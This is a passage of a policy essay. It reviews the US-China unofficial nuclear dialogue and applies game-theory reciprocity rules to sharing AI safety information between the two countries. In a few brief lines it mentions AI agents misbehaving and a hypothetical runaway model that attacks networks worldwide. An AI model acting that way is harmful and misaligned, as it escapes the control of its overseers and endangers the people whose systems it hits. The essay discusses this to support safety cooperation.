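The two teams also understood some terms differently. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they looked alarmed when an American said the United States wanted to strengthen it. Americans used "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which neither side has good reason to use nuclear weapons or start an arms race. The Chinese applied the phrase to the whole relationship and wondered whether Washington was really trying to prevent China's rise.

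Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the teams needed four to five years to reach a common understanding of basic concepts, and three to five years to build enough confidence to talk more frankly. At its average pace, the dialogue met only about four to seven times in three to five years.

Chinese participants then became more willing to say which subjects Beijing was reviewing or debating. From the late 2000s, they also disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. In 2008, according to Roberts, the Americans learned that Chinese leaders had reviewed whether to keep their pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. The Chinese delegation reported that the leaders had kept the pledge, but gave no details of the debate.

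Wheeler was more cautious about such revelations. He thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to know how closely the disagreements within a Chinese delegation matched the real debate in Beijing. The Americans could also take a long time to work out whether a remark signaled a coming change in policy or was only the speaker's opinion.

The Second Artillery, China's land-based missile force (later renamed the Rocket Force), took even longer to join and sent nobody to the first few meetings. Its officers began attending in the late 2000s, but they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the conference table, and some presented papers that gave the Americans valuable information about the force's strategy and operations. Retired officers came first, followed by officers on active duty. This fits Li Bin's 2011 prediction that practice in Track 1.5 meetings would make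 these officers more confident.

The format of a session also affected what people said. Chinese participants spoke more freely in small groups, in private conversations between sessions, and in exercises about fictional countries or about India and Pakistan. In an exercise about a crisis in North Korea, the Americans asked what China would do at a critical point, and the Chinese team responded by asking what the United States would recommend. The team later explained that it had to be careful, because Beijing would have trouble with North Korea if the North learned that China was discussing a North Korean collapse with Americans. Without that explanation, the Americans might have taken the team's reluctance to answer as distrust of the United States.

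### What each side told the other

The exchange was most unequal on missile defense. China's relatively small arsenal deters an attack only if some of its missiles could survive a first strike and get past American defenses, so Chinese participants wanted to know how many missiles those defenses could stop. They repeatedly pressed the American presenters for technical information. When the Americans asked about China's own missile defense program, the Chinese answered only that it was mainly a way to keep up with the technology. Santoro and Gromoll describe these sessions as more of an American "monologue" than a dialogue.

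The Americans still learned something from the questions the Chinese participants asked. Washington had offered China an official technical briefing on THAAD, a missile defense system the United States deployed in South Korea. Beijing declined, but the Chinese participants heard a briefing at the Track 1.5 dialogue. They asked whether operators could quickly reorient the system and how many batteries South Korea needed. Such specific questions suggested that the Chinese had already studied the system in depth, and showed the Americans which features China feared.

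Chinese participants sometimes gave substantial presentations. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general who took part, writes in Roberts' volume that two briefings were especially memorable. In one, the Americans explained how the United States and Russia verified their nuclear reductions. In the other, Hu Side, whom Yao calls China's top nuclear scientist, gave a comprehensive account of how China was modernizing its arsenal.

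In other presentations, Chinese participants explained that China worried about the SM-3, a type of American interceptor, because ships near the US coast could use advanced versions of it against Chinese missiles. Wheeler reports that most Americans had not previously appreciated this concern because the United States did not normally expect to station ships there for that purpose.

Perhaps the most useful thing the Americans learned was that some Chinese participants mistakenly thought the United States would have to back down if China destroyed American satellites early in a conflict, because US forces depend on them. The Americans replied that such an attack would be highly escalatory and could in some circumstances justify a nuclear response. The Chinese seemed incredulous. Both sides learned how a war might escalate by accident, without revealing any secrets about their weapons.

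Although the Americans supplied far more technical detail, they withheld the assurance that China wanted most, which was that the United States accepted "mutual vulnerability." This meant that each country could destroy the other whatever the other did first. Some very senior American participants acknowledged that this was already a fact, but explained that no president could say so publicly because Congress, American voters and allies such as Japan would object. The Chinese also complained that Washington would not say how much missile defense would be enough.

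### The organizers' verdict

Santoro and Gromoll accept that the United States gave China considerably more information than it received. But they argue the comparison is misleading, because China could already find most of the American material in unclassified government documents, such as the Nuclear Posture Reviews, which set out US nuclear policy. China published very little of this kind, so what its participants said was hard to get elsewhere. On this view, the dialogue was worthwhile for both sides, because the information the United States received was more significant, even though there was less of it.

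The first part of the argument is strong, since an American who explains a public document reveals little new information. But the explanation still has some value to the listener. Santoro and Gromoll themselves say the dialogue was an important way to explain the American documents, which Chinese readers sometimes misunderstood.

The second part is harder to assess, because information can be rare without being important or true. The two men do not estimate how much each thing the United States learned improved American policy. They also had reasons to defend the dialogue. Both took part in many rounds, Santoro helped organize it, and the agency that had funded it also sponsored their assessment.

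Two years later Santoro repeated the verdict in a paper about how to revive such talks. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, called it essential that sponsors know neither country gets more than the other. An organizer looking for sponsors would naturally want them to believe this. That doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to compare it with other assessments:

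| Assessment | Connection to the dialogue | Who benefited? |
|---|---|---|
| Santoro and Gromoll | Both took part and Santoro co-organized it | Both countries; China received more information, but the United States received rarer information |
| Roberts | Took part in most meetings and briefly co-organized it | The dialogue succeeded, but it is an "open question" whether the two sides benefited equally |
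| Yao, in Roberts' volume | Took part on the Chinese side | Both countries, which came to understand each other better |
| Wheeler | His institute helped organize the early rounds | American knowledge of China's nuclear plans grew only modestly and slowly, but the talks were worth continuing |

The five authors' disagreements are revealing because all of them favored dialogue. Roberts reports that some American experts thought China had gained more, partly because it learned to criticize US policy much more effectively. Others told him privately that the talks belonged to a less competitive era and that it was time to move on. The sponsoring agency also seems to have thought each meeting was producing fewer new insights, which weakens the claim that the United States kept receiving rare and significant information until the talks ended.

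Wheeler was the most skeptical about what the United States could learn. He wrote that the Chinese were expert at avoiding questions, were reluctant to send their most knowledgeable strategists, and could conceal whatever they chose to. He supported the talks mainly because they produced shared vocabularies, let each side explain its concerns, and kept the two countries in contact when official channels froze.

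China's later nuclear buildup is a partial test of Chinese participants' repeated statements that their country would not seek nuclear parity with the United States and that American fears of a "sprint to parity" were unfounded. In 2021, researchers found that China was building more than 100 new missile silos in its western desert. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024). The United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads.

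An American who had relied on those assurances might have been badly surprised by the speed of the buildup. But even 1,000 warheads would fall short of parity, and the Chinese participants had warned that American missile defenses and conventional weapons might force China to build a larger arsenal. They had also warned that China, unlike the Soviet Union, could afford an arms race. The Americans had heard the likely reasons for a buildup, but not how large it would be or when it would start.

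The Chinese experts may not have known either. Roberts found that Chinese leaders sometimes ignored their own specialists, and one Chinese participant complained that Beijing was not listening to them. Even an honest expert can mislead foreigners if the government is about to change course without telling the expert.

### Why Washington stopped paying

From the beginning, the United States saw the Track 1.5 dialogue mainly as preparation for official talks, which China kept refusing. Chinese participants expected Americans to use official talks to press for details of China's forces, and feared that nuclear weapons would come to dominate the whole relationship. After repeated American requests, they added that official talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 dialogue was working so well.

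The Americans had little to bargain with, because withholding information puts little pressure on a country that can get it another way. In 2010 Washington decided to give China a detailed briefing on the unclassified version of its new Nuclear Posture Review, but only in an official meeting. China declined, presumably because it was confident that it could learn what it wanted elsewhere. The THAAD briefing was also a weak incentive, since the Chinese participants heard one at the Track 1.5 dialogue after their government had turned down the official version.

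At the Beijing meeting of February 2015, the Americans warned that China's refusal of official talks and its lack of transparency were causing "mounting frustration" in Washington. Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro (2015) also noted in *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* that official talks looked impossible if they required China to reveal the exact size of its present and planned arsenal. Some Americans were sympathetic to a first round of official talks with only limited transparency.

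The dialogue began to break down in 2018. The Chinese side postponed that year's Beijing meeting, which Yao attributes to new American sanctions on the PLA's weapons-development department and its head. The two sides met in Hawaii in 2019, but no Rocket Force officers came. The Chinese side then failed to commit to a Beijing meeting that fall. The American sponsor gave it until March 2020 to reschedule, and ended the dialogue when it did not.

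Yao writes in Roberts' volume that the Americans gave China four reasons:

- The Chinese organizer had been slow to respond to calls for another Beijing meeting.
- China's secrecy and growing arsenal required more formal, official talks.
- The dialogue had failed to bring about such talks.
- China was sending less senior participants.

Roberts adds that Washington felt it had to carry out its threats to end the dialogue, and that the agency wanted to spend its limited money on talks among American allies and partners.

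Only the second reason given to China mentions transparency, and even there the Americans were arguing for official talks. The timing also suggests that unequal disclosure was not the main cause. Chinese participants disclosed least in the early years, when the dialogue was growing, and the Americans kept funding it for more than a decade. If China had accepted official talks in 2015 while concealing its exact numbers, Washington would probably have kept supporting the unofficial ones.

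Disclosure mattered indirectly. China resisted official talks partly because it did not want Americans to press it for more information, and this resistance was the main reason Washington lost patience. The dialogue was also producing fewer new insights, which made it easier to give up when money was short.

The decline in Chinese seniority is harder to interpret, because the Chinese were the first to send junior people although they had disclosed less. In a cycle of disappointment, the side that thinks it has told more should do this first. The reason may have had little to do with what anyone said in the meetings. Yao reports that US visas became harder to get and that officials harassed several Chinese participants at American airports, which made others less keen to travel. Santoro and Gromoll also mention immigration problems and sanctions as possible explanations for the missing officers.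 The US government may have helped cause the absences it later cited as a reason for ending the dialogue.

### What happened after the suspension

On November 6, 2023, the American and Chinese governments held arms control talks in Washington, their first in nearly five years. Kuramitsu (2023) reported in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* that the meeting produced no specific result. In May 2024, the State Department's top arms control official told Congress that China had not responded to the proposals the Americans made at the meeting for reducing nuclear risks. That July, China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended consultations on another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

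The unofficial nuclear talks restarted in March 2024, when about half a dozen Americans met Chinese scholars, analysts and former PLA officers for two days in a Shanghai hotel. The State Department knew about the meeting but did not take part. The Americans asked whether China might use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. According to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, the Chinese said they were convinced that China could win such a war without nuclear weapons. They also said China still held to its no-first-use pledge and had no interest in nuclear parity.

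The old difference in openness remained after the five-year break. Chinese participants discussed their country's intentions but gave no specifics about the modernization of its arsenal. This account comes from two American participants, including Santoro, and the Chinese delegates did not respond to Reuters. Santoro described "frustrations" on both sides but said both saw reason to continue and were planning more discussions for 2025, according to MTV Lebanon's *U.S. and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years*.

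### Laboratory visits and military exchanges

In 1991 China invited scientists from American nuclear laboratories to visit its nuclear weapons facilities. Wheeler notes that the head of technical intelligence at Los Alamos made the first visit with his deputy. This was a clear case of a weaker country choosing to show a rival something sensitive. Formal exchanges between the two countries' laboratories followed in the mid-1990s.

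These exchanges broke down amid allegations of Chinese spying. In May 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen secrets about seven American nuclear warheads. American nuclear scientists were in China at the time, and at a dinner for them Hu Side denounced the report and said it had seriously, and probably permanently, damaged the exchanges.

Many Americans concluded that openness had allowed theft. Chinese participants in the later nuclear dialogue cited the affair as proof that cooperation between specialists could backfire when their leaders did not trust each other. Before resuming the visits, the Chinese nuclear establishment wanted the US government to formally acknowledge that they had been useful.

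Contacts between the two militaries were even less reliable. Washington suspended them after the Chinese army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989 and resumed them only in 1994. Since then each government has repeatedly canceled or refused contact to show displeasure, as when China's defense minister declined an American call in February 2023. China also postponed a second round of official nuclear discussions in 2008 over an American arms sale to Taiwan. None of these interruptions depended on which side had disclosed more.

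American officers also complained that they showed Chinese visitors working bases and units, while the PLA showed Americans a few model units and staged demonstrations. In 2005 Rumsfeld became the first senior American to visit the headquarters of the Second Artillery, but the PLA turned down his request to see its main command center in the hills west of Beijing. In 2014 the US Navy invited China to a large naval exercise near Hawaii. China sent four ships to take part and an uninvited fifth to gather intelligence.

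Congress had already responded to such worries in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000, the 1999 law that restricts military contact with the PLA. The law lists 12 sensitive subjects, including advanced logistics, joint combat operations and access to defense laboratories, and makes an exception for search-and-rescue and humanitarian work. The limits apply whatever the PLA shows in return, so American officers cannot offer access to restricted subjects to encourage more Chinese openness. Chinese officials regularly list the law among the main obstacles to better military relations.

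Kevin Pollpeter proposed a narrower kind of exchange in a RAND report, *U.S.-China Security Management* (2004). Washington had cut back military contacts after a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane in 2001. Pollpeter thought the two countries were too suspicious of each other for broad military cooperation, but he recommended that they keep talking and that the United States use the contacts mainly for dialogue and information gathering.

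Under this approach, a visit is worth making if the Americans learn enough to justify what they reveal, even if the Chinese learn more. The approach suited a period when the American military was far stronger than the PLA and knew little about it. But a Chinese officer who knows that his visitors have come mainly to gather information has good reason to show them as little as possible.

By 2019 the PLA was much stronger, and Americans were less willing to accept unequal terms. Andrew Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College, called for "equitable reciprocity" in "U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations: Policy Considerations in a Changing Environment," an article in *Asia Policy*. Under this standard, the two sides could offer different things as long as the exchange was fair overall, but they could still disagree about what was fair. An American might value a tour of a missile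 base far more than a lecture on doctrine, while a Chinese officer might think the lecture reveals the more important fact.

Pollpeter judges a contact by whether the United States gains from it, and Erickson by whether it gains on fair terms. These tests can lead to opposite decisions about the same meeting. The nuclear dialogue would pass Pollpeter's test if its organizers are right about what the Americans learned, but it might fail Erickson's because China disclosed less about its forces and refused official talks.

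### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear dialogue suggests that AI talks need time before anyone can judge them fairly. A sponsor who counted disclosures after two years would have found prepared statements and arguments about vocabulary, and missed the franker discussions that followed. But AI changes much faster than nuclear arsenals. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and its successor in October, so if participants took four years to build trust, the models that existed when they started would no longer be useful to discuss. Talks that slow could still develop shared concepts, such as what counts as losing control of a system. To share information about particular models, participants need a quicker arrangement that works before they trust each other.

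The nuclear talks also became more informative when the officers responsible for the missiles joined them. Their counterparts in AI are the engineers who test models and respond when something goes wrong, and most of them work for private companies. The US government could decide for itself what to tell China about American missiles, but it cannot describe a company's failed safety test unless the company has told it about the test.

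The quantity-versus-significance argument also applies to AI, but the Americans cannot assume that they would always receive the more significant information. They could not test Chinese missiles themselves, so almost anything a Rocket Force officer said was rare information. In AI, anyone can download many leading Chinese models, while the most capable American models remain inside the companies that built them. A Chinese scientist's account of an unpublished safety failure would still be rare information for Americans, but an American engineer's account of how an unreleased model behaved would be just as rare for the Chinese, and perhaps more important.

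The balance of strength is also different. When the nuclear dialogue began, the American arsenal was many times larger than China's, and China believed that secrecy helped its missiles survive an attack. Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones, although China has far less computing power. Hiding a failed safety test does not protect a model the way hiding a missile's location protects the missile. A company may still fear embarrassment or sanctions, but these are better reasons to limit who hears about the failure than to tell nobody.

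AI safety may have more in common with nuclear security, the work of protecting nuclear material from theft and accidents. Santoro and Gromoll report that the two countries cooperated on this much more easily than on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Chinese participants admitted that they needed American expertise, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training center near Beijing. This cooperation did not require China to reveal how many warheads it had. An exchange about how to contain a runaway AI agent could similarly leave out military systems and model weights. Yet cooperation at the center slowed considerably as relations worsened, even though both countries still shared an interest in preventing nuclear theft.

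## Which rules can make cooperation depend on reciprocity?

The nuclear dialogue ran for 15 years without an agreed rule for deciding whether each side had contributed enough. Negotiators on AI could agree on one earlier. They could match disclosures one for one or trade them at an agreed ratio. One side could make a small gesture and wait for the other to respond. Both could contribute freely and expect the exchange to balance over the years, or each could act on safety for its own reasons and ask for nothing in return.

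No rule suits every kind of information. Bargaining works best when a disclosure mainly helps the side that receives it. If withholding a warning could let an accident spread across borders, a government that does so to punish the other side may also hurt itself.

### Matching disclosures one for one

Governments that distrust each other have a strong reason to use item-for-item matching, the strictest form of specific reciprocity. A skeptical U.S. senator or a Chinese security official can check it by counting each side's disclosures, and the two delegations don't need to agree on how valuable a report is. If one side stops sharing, the other has lost only one disclosure.

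But the two sides can exchange equal numbers of reports on unequal terms. Suppose the Americans gain 5 points from a Chinese report on a failed safety test, while China loses 3 by sharing it because doing so could lead to sanctions or break a secrecy rule. The Americans lose 1 point by sharing a report of their own, and China gains only 2 from it because it can already read a lot of similar material in public. These figures are invented, and each side's points measure only its own gains and losses.

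If the two sides trade one for one, the Americans receive 5 and give up 1, so they gain 4. China receives 2 and gives up 3, so it loses 1 and should refuse. China would turn down these terms even if it had no general objection to openness, though an American negotiator might blame the refusal on Chinese secrecy.

Matching also rewards trivial disclosures. If every report counts equally, each side has a reason to share its least sensitive material. A Chinese laboratory could offer a report with almost no useful information, the Americans could reply in kind, and the exchange would count as balanced although neither side learned much. The rule works better when the items are nearly identical, as when both countries run the same test on comparable models and swap the results.

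### Trading at a ratio

Relative reciprocity fixes the unequal terms by letting the two sides make different numbers of disclosures. If the Americans give two disclosures for each Chinese one, they receive 5 and lose 2, for a net gain of 3. China receives 4 and loses 3, for a net gain of 1. If the Americans give three for each Chinese one, their net gain is 2 and China's is 3. Either ratio leaves both sides better off than if neither disclosed anything, although the Americans would prefer the first and China the second. Erickson's "equitable reciprocity" and Cai's principle that information should flow both ways would each allow either ratio.

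The weakness is that each side knows only its own costs and benefits, and has a reason to misstate them. Suppose a disclosure really costs China 1, not 3. China would gain 1 from a one-for-one trade, but by insisting that the cost is 3 it might get two American disclosures and gain 3. The Americans could similarly claim that Chinese reports are hardly worth having. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading" (1983) that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

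Participants can partly check a claim that information is too sensitive to share against what the other side has already published. If a Chinese company has published a similar result in a product announcement, as Moonshot did with its hacking scores, the Chinese government can hardly call such results too sensitive. The same applies to an American laboratory that refuses to discuss a kind of failure it has already described in a system card.

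Exchanging unequal numbers of reports is also hard to defend at home. An American official who had given China three reports for every one received would have to persuade Congress that each Chinese report was worth three American ones, probably without being able to show the Chinese reports to anyone.

### When the exchange lasts

Even with a fair ratio, either delegation could cheat in any round by taking the other's disclosures and giving nothing back. If the exchange then ends for good, whether a delegation gains by cheating depends on how much it values the rounds it would lose.

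Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) represents this with a number, *w*, for how much the next round counts relative to the present one. It is below 1 because the talks may end for other reasons and because people usually prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later. If a side receives a benefit *b* and gives up *c* in every round, honest exchange brings it (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*) over time. Cheating brings it *b* once and nothing afterward. Honesty is at least as good when *w* is at least *c*/*b*. Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) gives almost the same condition for cooperation between animals or people who meet repeatedly.

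The table shows the result for the invented exchange:

| American disclosures for each Chinese one | American gain per round | Chinese gain per round | Lowest *w* for American honesty | Lowest *w* for Chinese honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.20 | None (China refuses) |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Two for one is the better deal for the Americans, but it is fragile because China gains so little from each round. Suppose both sides think there is a 70% chance that the next round will happen, and value a benefit in that round at 90% of the same benefit today. Then *w* is 0.63, and China would cheat at two for one, while both sides would stay honest at three for one. American negotiators who pushed for two for one could therefore end up with no exchange.

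If the chance of another round fell to 60%, *w* would be 0.54 and both bargains would fail. Quarrels over Taiwan or sanctions can therefore damage an AI exchange before anyone cancels a meeting, because a delegation that expects the talks to be suspended soon has less reason to keep its side of the bargain.

More frequent exchanges make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose China values a benefit a year from now half as much as the same benefit today. With annual rounds, *w* is 0.5, which is too low to sustain a two-for-one bargain. With quarterly rounds, *w* rises to about 0.84, which is high enough. Axelrod recommends breaking large agreements into small stages for this reason. His example is the Israeli withdrawal from Sinai after the 1973 war, which Henry Kissinger arranged in steps that matched Egyptian moves toward normal relations.

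These rules work only if each side can tell when the other has cheated. If the Americans can't distinguish an honest Chinese report from an empty one, the Chinese can cheat without ending the exchange.

### After a misread silence

Ending an exchange forever after one missed disclosure is a harsh rule, especially because delegates often misunderstand each other. Under tit-for-tat, a milder rule, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies what the other player did in the previous round.

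Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous with two computer tournaments. He invited experts to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by refusing to cooperate, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the 14 entries and won. It won again in the second tournament, where the 62 entrants knew the earlier results. It never outscored its opponent in any game, but it won overall because it got other programs to cooperate.

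Tit-for-tat has trouble with mistakes. Suppose that both sides follow it and that in the second round China's report is late because a ministry has to clear it. The Americans take the delay for a refusal:

| Round | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discloses | Discloses |
| 2 | Discloses, but the Americans think it refused | Discloses |
| 3 | Discloses | Withholds, to punish round 2 |
| 4 | Withholds, to punish round 3 | Discloses |
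| 5 | Discloses | Withholds, to punish round 4 |
| 6 | Withholds, to punish round 5 | Discloses |

The pattern can continue indefinitely, with each side convinced that it is only responding to the other. At two for one, the Americans now gain 3 over each pair of rounds instead of 6, and China gains 1 instead of 2. Another misreading might restore cooperation, or it might make both sides withhold at once.

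When Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive each move, tit-for-tat still came first, but mainly because many of the other strategies were even worse at recovering from misunderstandings. If two tit-for-tat players sometimes misread each other, they will cooperate only about half the time in the long run, however rare their errors are.

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found a fix for tit-for-tat, called generous tit-for-tat. A player using it always answers cooperation with cooperation, but sometimes also cooperates after a refusal. Nowak gives the rate of forgiveness as 1 − *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of cooperating and *b* is the benefit to the other player. The two sides in the AI example have different costs and benefits, so they can forgive at different rates.

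At two for one, China saves 3 by staying silent and loses 4 if the Americans retaliate. The Americans must therefore retaliate at least 75% of the time to make silence unprofitable, so they can forgive at most 25% of Chinese silences. At three for one, China loses 6 if they retaliate, so the Americans can forgive up to half. China can forgive up to 60% of American silences at two for one and up to 40% at three for one. These limits assume that both sides value the next round as much as the current one. If they value it less, they have to forgive less often.

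Even modest forgiveness quickly breaks the cycle. At the two-for-one limits, an American misreading has a 75% chance of causing American retaliation. China then has a 40% chance of retaliating in turn, so 30% of misreadings lead both sides to punish each other, and only 9% lead to a second full cycle.

Diplomats are unlikely to decide at random whether to retaliate. They could instead ask for an explanation and overlook the first missed report, but a partner who knows this can exploit their leniency. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010) report in *Reciprocity in International Studies* that tit-for-two-tats, which punishes only two refusals in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament if someone had entered it, but came 24th in the second.

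Axelrod suggests a smaller punishment, "nine-tenths of a tit for a tat." If the Americans owe two reports for each Chinese one, they might respond to a missing Chinese report by withholding one of their two and delivering the other. This shows China that it will receive less if it doesn't report, and gives Chinese officials less to retaliate against if the Americans were wrong.

Experiments with people give less support to the case for generosity. In a 1971 study that Crescenzi and colleagues review, teams of college students cooperated more with an opponent who played tit-for-tat than with one who played either of two more forgiving versions. But that study was about escaping mutual refusal to cooperate, whereas the argument for generosity is about misread moves. Crescenzi and colleagues also report only mixed evidence that governments use reciprocal strategies at all.

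One reason may be that governments are not single players. The political scientist Joanne Gowa, in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book in *International Organization*, argued that his approach understates the influence of what happens inside each country. American negotiators might want to overlook a late report, but Congress could demand that they stop sharing. Chinese officials could then mistake a domestic quarrel for retaliation.

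### Small first steps

Tit-for-tat tells each player to begin by cooperating, which is a lot to ask of two governments that each want the other to go first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side break such a deadlock with a series of small concessions. He called the strategy GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his six ground rules. The country that starts should:

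- begin with little risk, and take more only as the other side reciprocates;
- vary the initiatives, for example between science, trade and disarmament;
- keep the other side from predicting each initiative before announcing it;
- sincerely intend to reduce tension;
- announce each step publicly before taking it, and invite a response;
- continue for a considerable time, even without an immediate response.

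The last rule makes a government using GRIT more patient than one using tit-for-tat, which gives a suspicious counterpart time to decide that the first gesture was not a trick.

The usual example is President John F. Kennedy's announcement on June 10, 1963, that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to production of strategic bombers. The two countries soon agreed on a hotline and a treaty banning atmospheric tests. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* adds that both reduced their defense budgets and production of nuclear material for weapons.

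It is less clear that Kennedy was following Osgood. According to the Belfer Center article, Kennedy knew the book. Bidgood, a nonproliferation specialist, found that Kennedy's papers list a copy someone had sent him, which does not show that he read it. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The Cuban Missile Crisis of the previous October had also given both leaders a strong reason to reduce tension. The episode shows that a unilateral step can draw a quick response, but not that Osgood's method caused it.

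The exchange of gestures had slowed by autumn. West Germany objected, an American election was approaching, and the Soviets had begun offering initiatives too. Washington had to respond to these or damage the new mood, so it was losing control of a process it had started. Bidgood considers President George H. W. Bush's later initiatives another case of GRIT. In September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar measures eight days later.

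In the invented AI exchange, it makes sense for the Americans to go first because they lose less by disclosing. They could give China one report and promise a second once China sends one of its own. If China never replied, the Americans would lose 1. If China replied and the Americans withheld the second report, China would also lose 1. If China went first and received nothing, it would lose 3.

OpenAI published its agents' misbehavior and Moonshot described how it had limited its model's hacking skills, but these unilateral steps were not GRIT because neither company was inviting the other country's government or companies to respond. The White House would come closer to GRIT if it published part of its unreleased framework for evaluating models and asked Chinese regulators to publish something comparable about theirs.

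Kennedy could have resumed nuclear testing if Khrushchev had ignored his moratorium, but a government cannot take back a report that the other side has read. The first American disclosure should therefore be useful but do little harm if China never reciprocates. Because such a disclosure risks little, however, Chinese officials may doubt that it shows good faith, much as American analysts discounted China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

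Success with small steps may not carry over to larger ones. Bidgood cites the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who has been reliable on minor matters will stay reliable when it could gain more by cheating. For example, exchanging testing methods with China would give the Americans little evidence of whether it would report a serious accident in a military laboratory.

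Some proposals for AI therefore add checks as the stakes rise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States, China and possibly other countries first monitor AI developments and share relevant information. They would add secure communication channels and voluntary commitments on safe development in the second stage, and firmer limits and the groundwork for verifying them in the third. This plan uses GRIT's gradual approach but relies more on joint steps than on one country taking the initiative.

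### Letting the balance even out over time

Diffuse reciprocity avoids the delays that strict matching would cause. An American laboratory that discovers a serious flaw can tell its Chinese counterparts immediately, even if they have nothing to share in return yet. The two sides don't have to agree on what each report is worth, and one late answer doesn't start a cycle of retaliation.

The arrangement depends on both sides feeling obliged to contribute, as Keohane emphasized. If one side does not, the other may take a long time to notice. Suppose the Americans keep giving two disclosures a round for three rounds while China gives none. The Americans lose 6, which they could recover in two normal rounds. China gains 12, as much as from 12 rounds of honest exchange, so a partner that felt no obligation would be strongly tempted to withhold disclosures.

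Delayed reciprocity is harder to secure when the people involved change. Axelrod observes that executives who move to a new post every two years or so have less reason to cooperate, because they will be gone before the consequences arrive. An American administration that shared generously with China might leave office before China shared anything in return, and its successor might not know what China was expected to share or care about getting it.

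The nuclear dialogue came close to following this rule, but the Americans had no agreed date for judging whether the exchange was balanced, so their frustration built up until the sponsor set a deadline. Participants in AI safety dialogues could avoid this by reviewing the exchange once a year, which would allow for quiet months but limit how much either side could lose.

### Acting in parallel

Under the remaining rule, each country adopts the safety measures it considers worthwhile, whether or not the other reciprocates, and tells the other what it is doing. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel." He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, and that the most important decisions will happen within each country. Talks can still help by spreading good safety methods and showing each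 side that the other is not ignoring the danger.

The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is the best existing example. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's official summary included the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

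MacCarthy and Schonander argued for Brookings in July 2026 that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. In their account, each government thought it wise to keep humans in control, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Their argument is persuasive about the policy itself. A president has obvious reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, whatever Beijing does, and the United States had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

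The announcement itself may have involved more give and take. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitments that the United States, Britain and France had made. Six months later, China joined the American president in endorsing the principle. The request may have had no effect, but a country that follows a policy for its own reasons can still bargain over when to announce it. Announcing the policy has some value because others can then object if it changes.

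A parallel commitment is hard to undo because neither side made it in exchange for something from the other. If China suspended the AI talks tomorrow, Washington would have no more reason to let a machine control its missiles than it does now. Delegates also don't need to put a value on each other's contributions. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes extending the principle of human control to biological threats that AI makes worse, where each country also has its own reasons to be careful.

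This strength is also the rule's main limitation. Two governments acting in parallel will do only what each would have done alone, perhaps sooner or better because of what they have learned. In the invented exchange, every disclosure harms the side that makes it and brings it no direct benefit, so neither would disclose anything without a condition. The same applies to burdensome restraint. If a country would delay a powerful model only on condition that its rival did the same, two separate promises to be careful won't produce the delay.

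The nuclear statement also could not be checked, because it did not define human control or provide for inspections. Sheehan accepts that Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but he argues that a detailed conversation can show whether they have thought hard about it. Even officials who fully understand a risk may still decide to take it. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

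### When withholding backfires

The strict rules all rely on a threat to withhold information, and this is the main objection to applying them to safety. A country that refuses to explain how to contain a dangerous model may make its rival more likely to lose control of one. If that model then attacks computer networks around the world, the country that withheld the information will suffer too.

Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, applies this argument to models that make it easier to design biological or chemical weapons or to automate cyberattacks. Neither country gains if the other mishandles these risks, so he wants them to cooperate on detecting dangers, evaluating models and responding to incidents. The Cold War offers some support for this, as Siddiqui and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety to prevent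 unintended detonations while competing over the same weapons.

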